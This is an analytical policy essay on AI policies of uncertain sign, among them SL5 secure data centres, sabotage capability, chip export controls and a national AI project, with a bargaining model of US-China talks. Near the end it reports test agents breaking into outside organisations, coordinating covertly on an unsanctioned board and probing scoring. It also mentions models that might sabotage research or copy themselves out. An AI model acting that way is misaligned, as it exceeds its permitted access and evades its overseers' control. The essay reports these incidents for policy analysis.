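# AI policies that could reduce risk or backfire: secure data centres, sabotage capability, export controls and a Manhattan Project for AI

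## What it means for a policy's effect to have an uncertain sign

Well-informed people who share the same fears about advanced AI disagree about whether some policies meant to reduce the risk of a catastrophe would make one less likely or more likely. The effect of such a policy has an uncertain sign, meaning that it could be positive or negative. The main examples are data centres secured against foreign states, the capability to sabotage a rival country's AI projects, export controls on AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and a government-led programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Arguments over other AI policies are often about their cost or how much good they would do.

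### Some terms about AI

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called its weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training and running a model takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. A frontier model (one at or near the most capable level in existence) needs many thousands of these chips, in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Much of the policy debate depends on the fact that a spy could in principle carry off a model on a few storage drives, whereas a government would struggle to hide the chips that produced it.

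Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Many of the proposals respond to the prospect of an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly once AI systems do most AI research. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, cites economic models in which automated research makes as much progress in months as would take many years at the current rate.

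AI progress in 2026 has been fast, though analysts dispute how fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), expect that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than the benchmarks and forecasts suggest.

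### Sign and size

A policy's overall effect is the difference between the world with the policy and the world without it, counting all benefits and harms. A policy is sign-uncertain if it is unclear whether that difference is good or bad, not just how large it is.

An example with invented figures shows how an uncertain sign differs from three similar things. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and the United States and China will either negotiate over AI or race. The table gives the change in that chance, in percentage points, under four imaginary policies. A minus sign means less risk.

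| Policy | If they negotiate | If they race |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain size | −1 | −6 |
| Known side effect (−4 from the main effect, +1 from the side effect) | −3 | −3 |
| Plain failure | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain sign | +4 | −6 |

Someone who backs the policy whose effect is uncertain in size may badly misjudge its value and still be right to back it. The policy with a known side effect has a drawback that is easy to subtract from its benefit, and the net effect is the same in both futures. The failed policy wastes money and leaves the risk at 20%.

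With the last policy, a mistake leaves the risk at 24%, higher than if nobody had acted. Whether the policy lowers the risk on average also depends on how likely a race is. If the chance of a race is 50%, the policy lowers the risk by one percentage point on average. If the chance is 30%, it raises the risk by one point, and it breaks even at 40%. Hardly anyone would claim to know the odds of a US-China race to within ten points, so two careful people can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether the policy raises or lowers the risk.

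Almost any policy could do harm in some future, so the difference between a side effect and an uncertain sign is one of degree. A recommendation by Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the AI safety research centre Constellation, shows where the line might fall. His *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a December 2025 guest post on the blog of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the US government to hire more people who understand AI. He conceded that this could do more harm than good, because added expertise might help bad regulation to pass or help the executive branch to take control of the industry. He judged the danger minor and kept the recommendation. A policy's sign is uncertain when the analyst cannot dismiss the possible harm as minor.

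Some policy writers deliberately look for measures at the safe end of this range. Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, and "low-regret" usually describes a policy that its backers would have little reason to regret whatever happens.

### Good for whom, and compared with what

The sign of a policy's effect depends first on the goal. Controls that keep advanced chips out of China help keep the United States ahead, at least for a time. To conclude that they also lower the risk of catastrophe for everyone, we need a further premise. Marsh offers two: that a longer American lead would let the country devote more of its resources to safety without falling behind, and that the United States is more likely than China to use the long-run future wisely. Readers who expect Washington to use its lead to go faster will reject the first premise, and people in Beijing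 are unlikely to accept the second. Without either premise, a policy can fully succeed as national strategy while its effect on global risk remains uncertain.

People who agree on lowering risk for everyone may still differ over which catastrophe worries them most. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rated four broad directions for AI development on four dangers: loss of control over AI systems, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and "lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime. They rated today's light-touch regime high for loss of control and misuse, and middling for war and lock-in. They rated a US national project to build advanced AI high for loss of control, war and lock-in, but low for misuse, because the government would restrict who has the technology.

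On these ratings, moving from the light-touch regime to a national project reduces the risk from terrorists but increases the risks of war and tyranny. People could therefore reasonably call the move an improvement or a disaster, depending on whether they most fear engineered pandemics or a third world war.

The same ratings show that the sign depends on which alternative the policy is compared with. Barnett and Scher rated an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI low for loss of control, misuse and war. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours such a halt. Compared with a halt, the national project is worse on three of the four dangers and better on none. Compared with present conditions, it is better on some dangers and worse on others. The ratings are the judgement of two people with a declared preference, and nobody has measured the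 underlying risks. Still, much apparent disagreement about a national project may come from people comparing it with different alternatives.

### Four scenarios

The sign depends also on how the future unfolds. Marsh describes four scenarios, which the AI Futures Project had been using internally:

- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Each needs to verify that the other is keeping the agreement, for instance by tracking chips.
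- Plan B: the US government, without a strong international agreement, builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on alignment research, which seeks to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The government coordinates with willing AI projects and sabotages uncooperative ones, such as Chinese projects.
- Plan C: companies lead the race and the government stays largely out of it. The leading companies have some concern for alignment and gather compute and power quickly, hoping to buy time for safety later.
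- Plan D: companies race without restraint. The leading company is unconcerned about alignment, though a handful of employees work on it.

Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest and Plans C and D the most dangerous. He writes that existential risks are "at least half as likely" under Plan A as under Plan B, evidently meaning half as likely or less. He also thinks Plan A is the least likely of the four to happen, and Plan C or D the most likely.

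Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives rough durations for a similar scheme. Strong international cooperation would allow about ten years for safety work, a committed US government one to three years, and a cautious leading company two to nine months. In his Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute.

The plan labels have since changed a little. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a full scenario for its preferred path, which it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, then explained the options in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In that account, "burn the lead", which Marsh used as another name for Plan B, refers to Plan C, and Plan B adds sabotage and other conflict with China. A new Plan S means shutting AI development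 down. The group puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%.

The odds of a Plan A agreement affect whether chip controls are likely to help or backfire. Marsh thinks the controls are probably useful in a Plan B world where AGI arrives soon, because they deny China compute at a critical time. But they also encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips make a Plan A agreement harder to carry out, so the case for the controls is weaker if such an agreement seems within reach.

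Whether export controls help also depends partly on how fast AI progresses. A chip embargo takes effect quickly, but the domestic chip industry it encourages China to build takes years to mature. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, much of that harm would come too late to matter. If Naam is right that real-world capability lags well behind the forecasts, the harm has time to grow as large as the benefit.

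Even the slowdown at the centre of Plan A could start to increase risk if it went on too long. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a sympathetic account by a contributor to the scenario, gives three reasons. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse eventually. A cheating state might conceal perhaps 1.5% of its chips and turn them into a decisive advantage after something over a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, until a dangerous model no longer needs a data centre that inspectors can find. The account therefore favours a pause of a decade or two, to allow time to solve alignment without bringing back the race the pause was meant to prevent.

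### Five low-confidence policies and four ways to backfire

Near the end of his post Marsh lists five policies in which he has low confidence, each with a benefit that he takes seriously:

- Data centres built to security level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels of protection for weights set out by RAND, a US research organisation. Such centres, meant to withstand the most capable states, would greatly reduce the risk that someone steals a model.
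- Preparation to sabotage an adversary's data centres, for example by building up offensive cyber forces, which could help the United States to gain a significant lead.
- Export controls on AI chips, which would deny China significant amounts of compute.
- Export controls on chip-making equipment, which would delay China's efforts to manufacture its own chips.
- A "Manhattan Project for AI", which could reduce racing among American developers.

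He doubts some of these policies more than others. He finds equipment controls somewhat more promising than chip controls, and he is pessimistic that a US-only Manhattan Project would solve alignment. He sees "significant sign-uncertainty" in measures that strengthen the United States against China, partly because a stronger American position could either draw China into a deal or make one less likely. He is comfortable recommending a congressional committee on AGI, a registry of AI chips, and preparations to convert data centres so they can run approved models but not train new ones.

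The post's argument relies on scenarios, with no data or numerical estimates for the five policies. Most of the AI Futures staff tentatively agree with it, though they disagree with one another about export controls. The post is better evidence that informed people are unsure than of how large any of the harms would be.

Marsh's worries fall into four groups, and several of the policies raise more than one. The first is less visibility. Poor security works a little like transparency, because outsiders can find out what a company has built. An SL5 data centre keeps out thieves, but it may also let a developer go through an intelligence explosion in secret. Sabotage programmes can reduce visibility indirectly, since a country that expects an attack will harden its facilities. Smuggling under chip controls hides where the chips are.

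The chief danger of a sabotage capability is escalation. The United States and China already face a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make the other feel less safe. If China saw the United States preparing to disable Chinese data centres, it might launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later. Marsh thinks this could lead to war.

A Manhattan Project for AI would be a single national programme that put the most powerful AI in very few hands. Leaders in a race with China could plausibly claim that strategy required exclusive access and that openness would slow the country down. Marsh also doubts that government would run such a project as competently as private companies. Incompetence alone might only make the project fail, as in the third row of the table, but if a small group seized power, people would be worse off than if the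 project had never begun.

Finally, a policy can reduce competition in some ways and increase it in others. A national project might end the contest among American companies but intensify the one with China. Better security protects a developer's lead, but it could also speed up the race, because a company has less reason to push the frontier if it expects thieves to copy its next model. Controls on chip-making equipment hold back Chinese factories at first but give China a stronger motive to develop its own machines, and Marsh suspects that the second effect may outweigh the first in the long term.

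## How a stronger US position can help or hurt a deal with China

Export controls and the ability to sabotage data centres would both put the United States in a better position if it ended up racing China to advanced AI. In negotiation terms, they would improve its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement), which is what a party gets if there is no deal. This matters for a US-China slowdown because a better American BATNA could make a deal either more or less likely.

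Marsh thinks a stronger US position could either help or hurt a deal. If the race is zero-sum, with each side's gain the other's loss, anything that improves US prospects without a deal worsens China's, which gives China more reason to settle and the United States less. He therefore expects a stronger US position to help when the United States wants a deal and China is stalling, and to hurt when China is pushing for a deal that the United States does not want. A simple model from the study of war makes this argument more precise and shows where it needs correcting.

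### The bargaining model

The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version in 1995 to explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. It applies to an AI race as follows.

1. Set the value of everything at stake at 1. Think of it as influence over the world after advanced AI arrives.
2. Without a deal, the two countries race. The United States wins everything with probability p, and China wins everything with probability 1 − p.
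3. Racing costs the United States c_US and China c_CN, whoever wins. These costs include money, the chance of war, and the chance that a hurried developer loses control of its AI.
4. On average, then, the race is worth p − c_US to the United States and 1 − p − c_CN to China. These are their BATNAs.
5. A deal gives the United States some share of the stakes and China the rest. The United States accepts any share above p − c_US, and China accepts any share above 1 − p − c_CN. China's condition amounts to an American share below p + c_CN.

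The bargaining range, the set of deals that both parties prefer to no deal, therefore runs from an American share of p − c_US to one of p + c_CN. Its width, c_US + c_CN, does not depend on p. Since racing destroys value, some division always leaves both sides better off than a race, however lopsided the race would be, though the weaker side gets a smaller share.

This result assumes that the two governments agree on the odds, care only about the average outcome, can divide the stakes however they like and will keep their word. Real governments may violate all four assumptions, but it helps to see first what follows if the assumptions hold.

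### Raising the odds of winning

In this constructed example, the United States loses 0.20 by racing and China loses 0.15, so the range is 0.35 wide. Suppose also that the only deal on offer is an equal split, perhaps because neither leader could defend anything less at home. The last row shows what happens if the United States loses less by racing.

| US chance of winning | US cost of racing | Value of race to US | Value of race to China | US shares both would accept | Response to an equal split |
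|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 to 0.45 | China refuses |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Both accept |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 to 0.75 | Both accept |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 to 0.95 | US refuses |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 to 0.75 | US refuses |

A policy that adds 20 percentage points to the American chance of winning can make a deal possible or prevent one, depending on the starting point. If it raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5, the race's value to China falls from 0.55 to 0.35, so China now accepts a deal that gives it half the stakes. If it raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.8, the race's value to the United States rises from 0.40 to 0.60, so the United States rejects a deal it would have accepted before.

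With these costs, both sides accept an equal split if America's chance of winning the race is between 0.35 and 0.70. Outside that range, a deal is still possible on other terms. At 0.8, for example, both countries would prefer a 70–30 split in America's favour to a race. A stronger American position therefore leaves room for a deal but can rule out particular terms. This matters a lot if an equal split is the only deal that both governments could persuade their own people to accept.

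### Making the race cheaper or safer

Marsh warns that "derisking a race could shrink the bargaining range", and the last row of the table shows this happening. When the American cost of racing falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and the chance of winning stays at 0.6, the range narrows from 0.35 to 0.20.

But the warning applies only to measures that make racing cheaper or safer. A measure that only improves the US odds of winning shifts the range of deals both sides would accept without narrowing it. Marsh does not distinguish between the two kinds. He says improving the BATNA reduces the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, but his examples are a law letting the government pool computing power to extend the US lead and a better ability to sabotage Chinese data centres. Both would mainly raise the odds of winning, and sabotage could make the race more dangerous.

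The distinction also weakens the hopeful half of his argument. Better American odds of winning lower China's odds, so they do push Beijing towards a deal. But making the race safer for the United States doesn't make it worse for China. The race is worth 0.25 to Beijing in both rows where the American chance is 0.6. Safer racing can therefore make Washington less interested in a deal without making Beijing any more interested. If the safety gains also protected China, as they might if the main danger were an AI that escaped everyone's control, racing would become less harmful to China too, and the range of deals acceptable to both sides would narrow from both ends.

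A policy that only raised China's cost of racing would widen the range of deals both countries would accept. If chip controls raised that cost from 0.15 to 0.25 and did nothing else, the range would grow to 0.45 and the United States would be no more eager to race. Real chip controls would presumably also raise the US odds of winning, so the range would shift as it widened. Most of the disputed policies change both the odds and the costs, and nobody can measure either with much confidence.

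A safety measure can also be worth adopting even if it makes a deal less likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a deal carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and a race 20%, and that the two are equally likely. The overall risk is 12.5%. A measure that cuts the race's risk to 10% is worth having even if it rules out a deal, because the overall risk still falls to 10%. Smaller improvements to the safety of racing are more likely to backfire. A measure that cuts the race's risk only to 18% raises the overall risk if it pushes the chance of a deal below about 42%.

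### Why talks fail when a deal exists

If the bargaining model's assumptions held, the two governments would always agree on terms, however narrow the range acceptable to both. Political scientists usually give three reasons why governments might fail to agree: private information, stakes that are hard to divide, and promises that the other side cannot trust.

Each government knows more about its own AI projects than about its rival's, and each has a motive to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. Suppose the United States puts its chance of winning at 0.8, while China puts the American chance at 0.4. With the original costs, the United States holds out for at least 0.60 of the stakes, and China will concede at most 0.55. The talks fail, although the two would reach a deal if they agreed on the odds.

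In general, no deal is possible if the American estimate exceeds the Chinese one by more than the two sides' combined loss from racing. Reducing that loss can therefore prevent a deal, because it reduces how far the estimates can differ. If the combined loss is 0.35, a deal is possible with a difference of up to 35 percentage points, but if it is 0.20, a difference of 21 points rules one out.

The first agreement Marsh proposes would reduce this kind of disagreement. Each country would be open about its AI progress and let the other verify what happens in its large data centres, but the agreement would not yet limit what either may build. By the same reasoning, anything that hides progress makes the two governments more likely to misjudge each other.

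Indivisible stakes could also make a deal difficult. If the first country to build superintelligence gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals, the US and China might be unable to divide that advantage between them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI would deliver such a lead, because the leading country would first have to reduce the likely damage from retaliation to a tolerable level. Even if AI did deliver it, one country could compensate the other with favourable trade terms or a share of the economic gains. Indivisible stakes are probably the least serious of the three obstacles, at least while both governments believe they could survive coming second.

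The hardest problem is trusting that a deal will last when the balance of power changes. Suppose the United States and China agree on an equal split when the American chance of winning the race is 0.5, and both expect automated research to raise it to 0.9 within a year. Racing would then be worth 0.70 to the United States, so Washington would demand new terms that leave China with at most 0.30. Racing now is worth 0.35 to China, so China does better to refuse the deal, even if the Americans offering it are sincere. This ignores whatever China would gain from the deal before the terms change. Patell and Guest cite a 2006 paper by Robert Powell as the canonical example of bargaining that fails in this way even though neither side is hiding anything.

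A lead that is still growing is therefore a worse basis for a deal than an equally large lead that has levelled off. A growing lead makes waiting look dangerous to the weaker side, and in the extreme case could tempt it into a preventive attack. A policy that is expected to keep increasing the US advantage might therefore drive China away from a deal, even though China would have negotiated if the same advantage had been fixed.

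Patell and Guest, who work at two AI policy institutes, examine whether the United States could make a narrow promise believable: that a United States with overwhelming AI would not use it to threaten other countries' survival. One method is to "tie hands" with a public pledge, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. They see two weaknesses in this method. To deter even an aggressive American government, the damage would have to outweigh the gains from cheating, which might be enormous. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country seemed to benefit.

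Intentions can also change. A new president may not share the last one's aims, and officials who mean well today may think differently once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful if China is unsure about its prospects. Beijing may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is close to one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect to catch up later. The American promise would then only have to make waiting look safer than extreme measures, even if the promise were imperfect or temporary. This is plausible, but the argument is theoretical, and Patell and Guest do not estimate how much reassurance Chinese leaders would need.

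Verification solves only part of the problem, because inspectors can reveal a violation but cannot stop a much stronger country from violating the agreement openly. Marsh points out that as the race goes on, there are more chips to track and China makes more of its own. He expects a late deal to be harder to verify, with higher stakes and worse information. That counts against building a commanding lead before negotiating.

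### Where US-China talks stand

By late November 2026 the US and China had begun to talk about AI, but they had announced no limits on developing it. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The presidents also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's foreign ministry announced the same two steps as part of an eight-point consensus, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

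Trump made clear at the time that he did not intend to slow down. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he says the American lead is "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and adds, "I'm not looking to open it up." He also accuses China of wanting to stop American progress because China is behind. If he meant what he said, he had ruled out even the mutual openness that Marsh suggests as a first step.

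His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a somewhat broader agenda in early November. In a speech reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of the technology. Shared testing methods would be useful whether or not the two countries race, but neither government would learn from them how far along the other is unless the results were shared too.

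Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules and two days after Beijing threatened countermeasures. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

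The incident channel seems to have made little progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" it, and that its scope and operation were still unclear. That is weaker than what the White House announced in September.

Bessent announced the most concrete result after the trip, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He said that this had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included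 the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have not yet explained how anyone would monitor compliance or settled which operations count as major.

Trump's position is hard to pin down. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Yonhap, *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*). The same day, he told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured moderate regulation for safety reasons and wanted to work on sensible rules together (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026, *Trump*, Reuters). The two statements are compatible if he means rules that Washington and Beijing would write for themselves, but he has not described any.

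Taken at face value, these positions are closer to the table's row where the American chance is 0.8 than to the 0.3 row. Trump believes he has a large lead and sees no reason to give it up, while Xi asks for coordination. If that picture is right, adding to American strength is more likely to make the US less willing to agree to a deal than to make China more willing. Marsh thinks a stronger US position could make a deal much less likely in this case.

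There are reasons to doubt this picture, though. Leaders who expect to bargain have a motive to sound unwilling, and Trump's boasts about the US lead may be partly for show. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for communication and human control but did not offer to limit Chinese AI. Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it is allowed to buy under licence, as it tries to build up its own chip industry. This could mean that China is preparing for a long race.

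The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements.

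## Data centres secured against foreign states

Data centres built to security level 5 (SL5) would protect model weights from foreign states, but they would hide much AI progress, which could make a US-China deal harder to reach. Marsh worries about this loss of visibility, and also that better security could speed up the AI race.

### RAND's five levels

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building, and estimated which attackers could use each one. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker and adds to the measures of the level below.

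| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
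| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The same intelligence service could be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. An attack at SL4 is one of the hundred or more operations the service can carry out in a year, while an attack at SL5 is one of the handful that matter most to it.

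RAND claims only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" stop most of these top-priority operations. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### What SL5 would require

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a more detailed design, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, as a preliminary draft for AI companies. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from those companies. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

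In their design, models would be developed, trained and used internally on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights would be kept in smaller enclaves that run only approved and signed code. A physical limit on how fast data could leave an enclave would make it hard to get the weights out, even for an intruder who had beaten every other defence. At an illustrative one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take about three months.

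Such a limit also hinders legitimate work. Each enclave has to fit within one facility, and any large batch of data sent between enclaves has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

Hardware is the slowest part to change. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, so an attacker who controls that processor may be able to reach the model. Chipmakers' commercial security plans don't cover physical attacks. Better chips would take years to develop, and buyers who want a say in the design need to ask early. RAND's SL5 would restrict hardware to parts made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier. That would be a big change for the United States, which depends on Chinese manufacturers for key data-centre components, according to *America's Superintelligence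 Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025).

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers. People in the most sensitive tiers would be interviewed, intensively monitored and restricted in what they do after leaving, and critical operations would need two people's approval. The task force doubts that companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Vetting could also exclude many of the best researchers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* cites one count in which nearly half of top researchers come originally from China. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told the magazine that the strictest rules would cover only small groups, because most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the weights.

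A model's weights and the methods behind it could still leak. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Rivals can also learn how a model works without obtaining it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can give away a valuable research technique.

### Cost, time and the state of security in 2026

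The cost depends on what the data centre is for. For inference, which means running models that have already finished training, a small proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and an enterprise-scale version $277–345 million, according to RAND estimates cited by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, according to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

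In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is now enough for an SL5 site that runs but does not train models, provided users accept fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access. Thiergart and colleagues have the more ambitious goal that, by 2028 or 2029, AI companies should be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

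Inference-only sites are therefore the cheapest to build and probably the least likely to backfire. AI systems doing research there could plan experiments, but they would need another site to train their successors. The fear of a hidden intelligence explosion applies mainly to the much larger secure sites that could also train models.

Outside assessments put companies still well short of SL5. In mid-2025 none of them met even SL3, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). IFP wrote in August 2026 that companies could not stop well-resourced state attackers from taking their weights, which implies that they were below SL4. The companies' own promises vary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some had made no public commitment on weight security.

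IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start. The US standards agency NIST has published draft guidance, but companies don't have to follow it, as *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) explains. Existing standards also give too little guidance on protecting checkpoints, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*. Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training, and a thief who takes one has a working copy of the model at that stage.

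Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. A company would bear only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state compromised its systems, and one that spends heavily on security could fall behind competitors that don't.

### What SL5 would prevent

Nobody knows how often states steal AI models' weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025. But company insiders told Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. One researcher repeated a joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

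These claims are hard to weigh because the insiders are anonymous and Harris and Harris were arguing for much tighter security. But the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence against the claims. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A thief would gain a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and could run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. The theft would matter most if the model could do AI research by itself. IFP expects foreign states to prioritise stealing such a model, because they could use it to automate the training of their own models.

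Some of the people calling for better security would profit from it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI as the top priority. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and auditing to AI developers. They disclose this, and reviewers without a financial interest checked the recommendations for bias. The conflict of interest is a reason to be cautious about which services to buy, but it does little to weaken the case that theft would be harmful.

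SL5 could also help contain an AI system. Thiergart and colleagues say the defences against foreign states overlap substantially with those against a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere, but their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at such a model.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

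At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

An air gap would probably have prevented all these break-ins, since the agents would have had no route to the outside, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from organising among themselves. The incidents are better evidence for isolated test networks than for the whole of SL5, because a company can disconnect a test network without vetting its researchers like intelligence officers or waiting years for better chips. IFP recommends testing future models inside a secure cluster for this reason.

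### Who learns from leaks

Weak security differs from the transparency Marsh compares it to, because a spy who steals a model reports to his own government and has every reason to keep quiet about it. Harris and Harris think China's leaders may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. If so, weak security lets Beijing learn about American AI while Congress, regulators and the public learn nothing. It also doesn't help Washington learn about Chinese projects.

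Some leaks make a model available to everyone. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites models from Meta and Mistral. But such a leak reveals only one model, and outsiders would still have little idea how quickly the developer was improving the next one.

What Beijing learns could still help keep the peace by bringing the two governments' estimates of who would win a race closer together. It could also frighten the weaker side if its spies discovered that the leader was about to extend its lead. China's leaders don't need the weights to know how far the Americans have got, so the US government could in principle guard the weights while telling China openly about its general progress.

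Much of the process is already hidden from the public. Marsh himself writes that a significant share of AGI development happens in secret. IFP says the leading companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve paying customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research inside the company. The best public figures on how much research AI does at OpenAI come from OpenAI itself. A company could therefore get well into an intelligence explosion today while outsiders saw only what it chose to publish.

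That makes the loss of visibility from SL5 smaller than it first appears, but the public does sometimes learn things that companies would have kept quiet, and employees are one source. Harris and Harris learned of the alleged thefts from insiders, who also complained that companies were cracking down on researchers suspected of talking to the government. Secret sites, heavy monitoring and restrictions on former staff would make such conversations riskier. Nevo points out that the strictest rules would cover only a few people, but those few might be among the first to see that something had gone wrong.

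Outsiders also learn from accidents what a company's AI agents have done. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An air gap around the agents would have prevented the attack, but outsiders would then have had to rely on OpenAI to admit what its agents had tried to do.

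SL5 would not completely hide a large data centre, which would still need power and chips and give off heat. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power with satellites, infrared sensors and supply-chain records, and other countries could watch American sites in similar ways. These methods reveal a site's size but much less about what happens inside. If automated researchers found ways to get far more from the same chips, the building might look no different from outside.

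The visibility argument is therefore a weak reason to tolerate theft, but a stronger reason to worry that staff at secure sites cannot speak out and that outsiders cannot see incidents there. Requiring these sites to disclose what happens inside them could reduce that worry.

### Whether protection encourages racing

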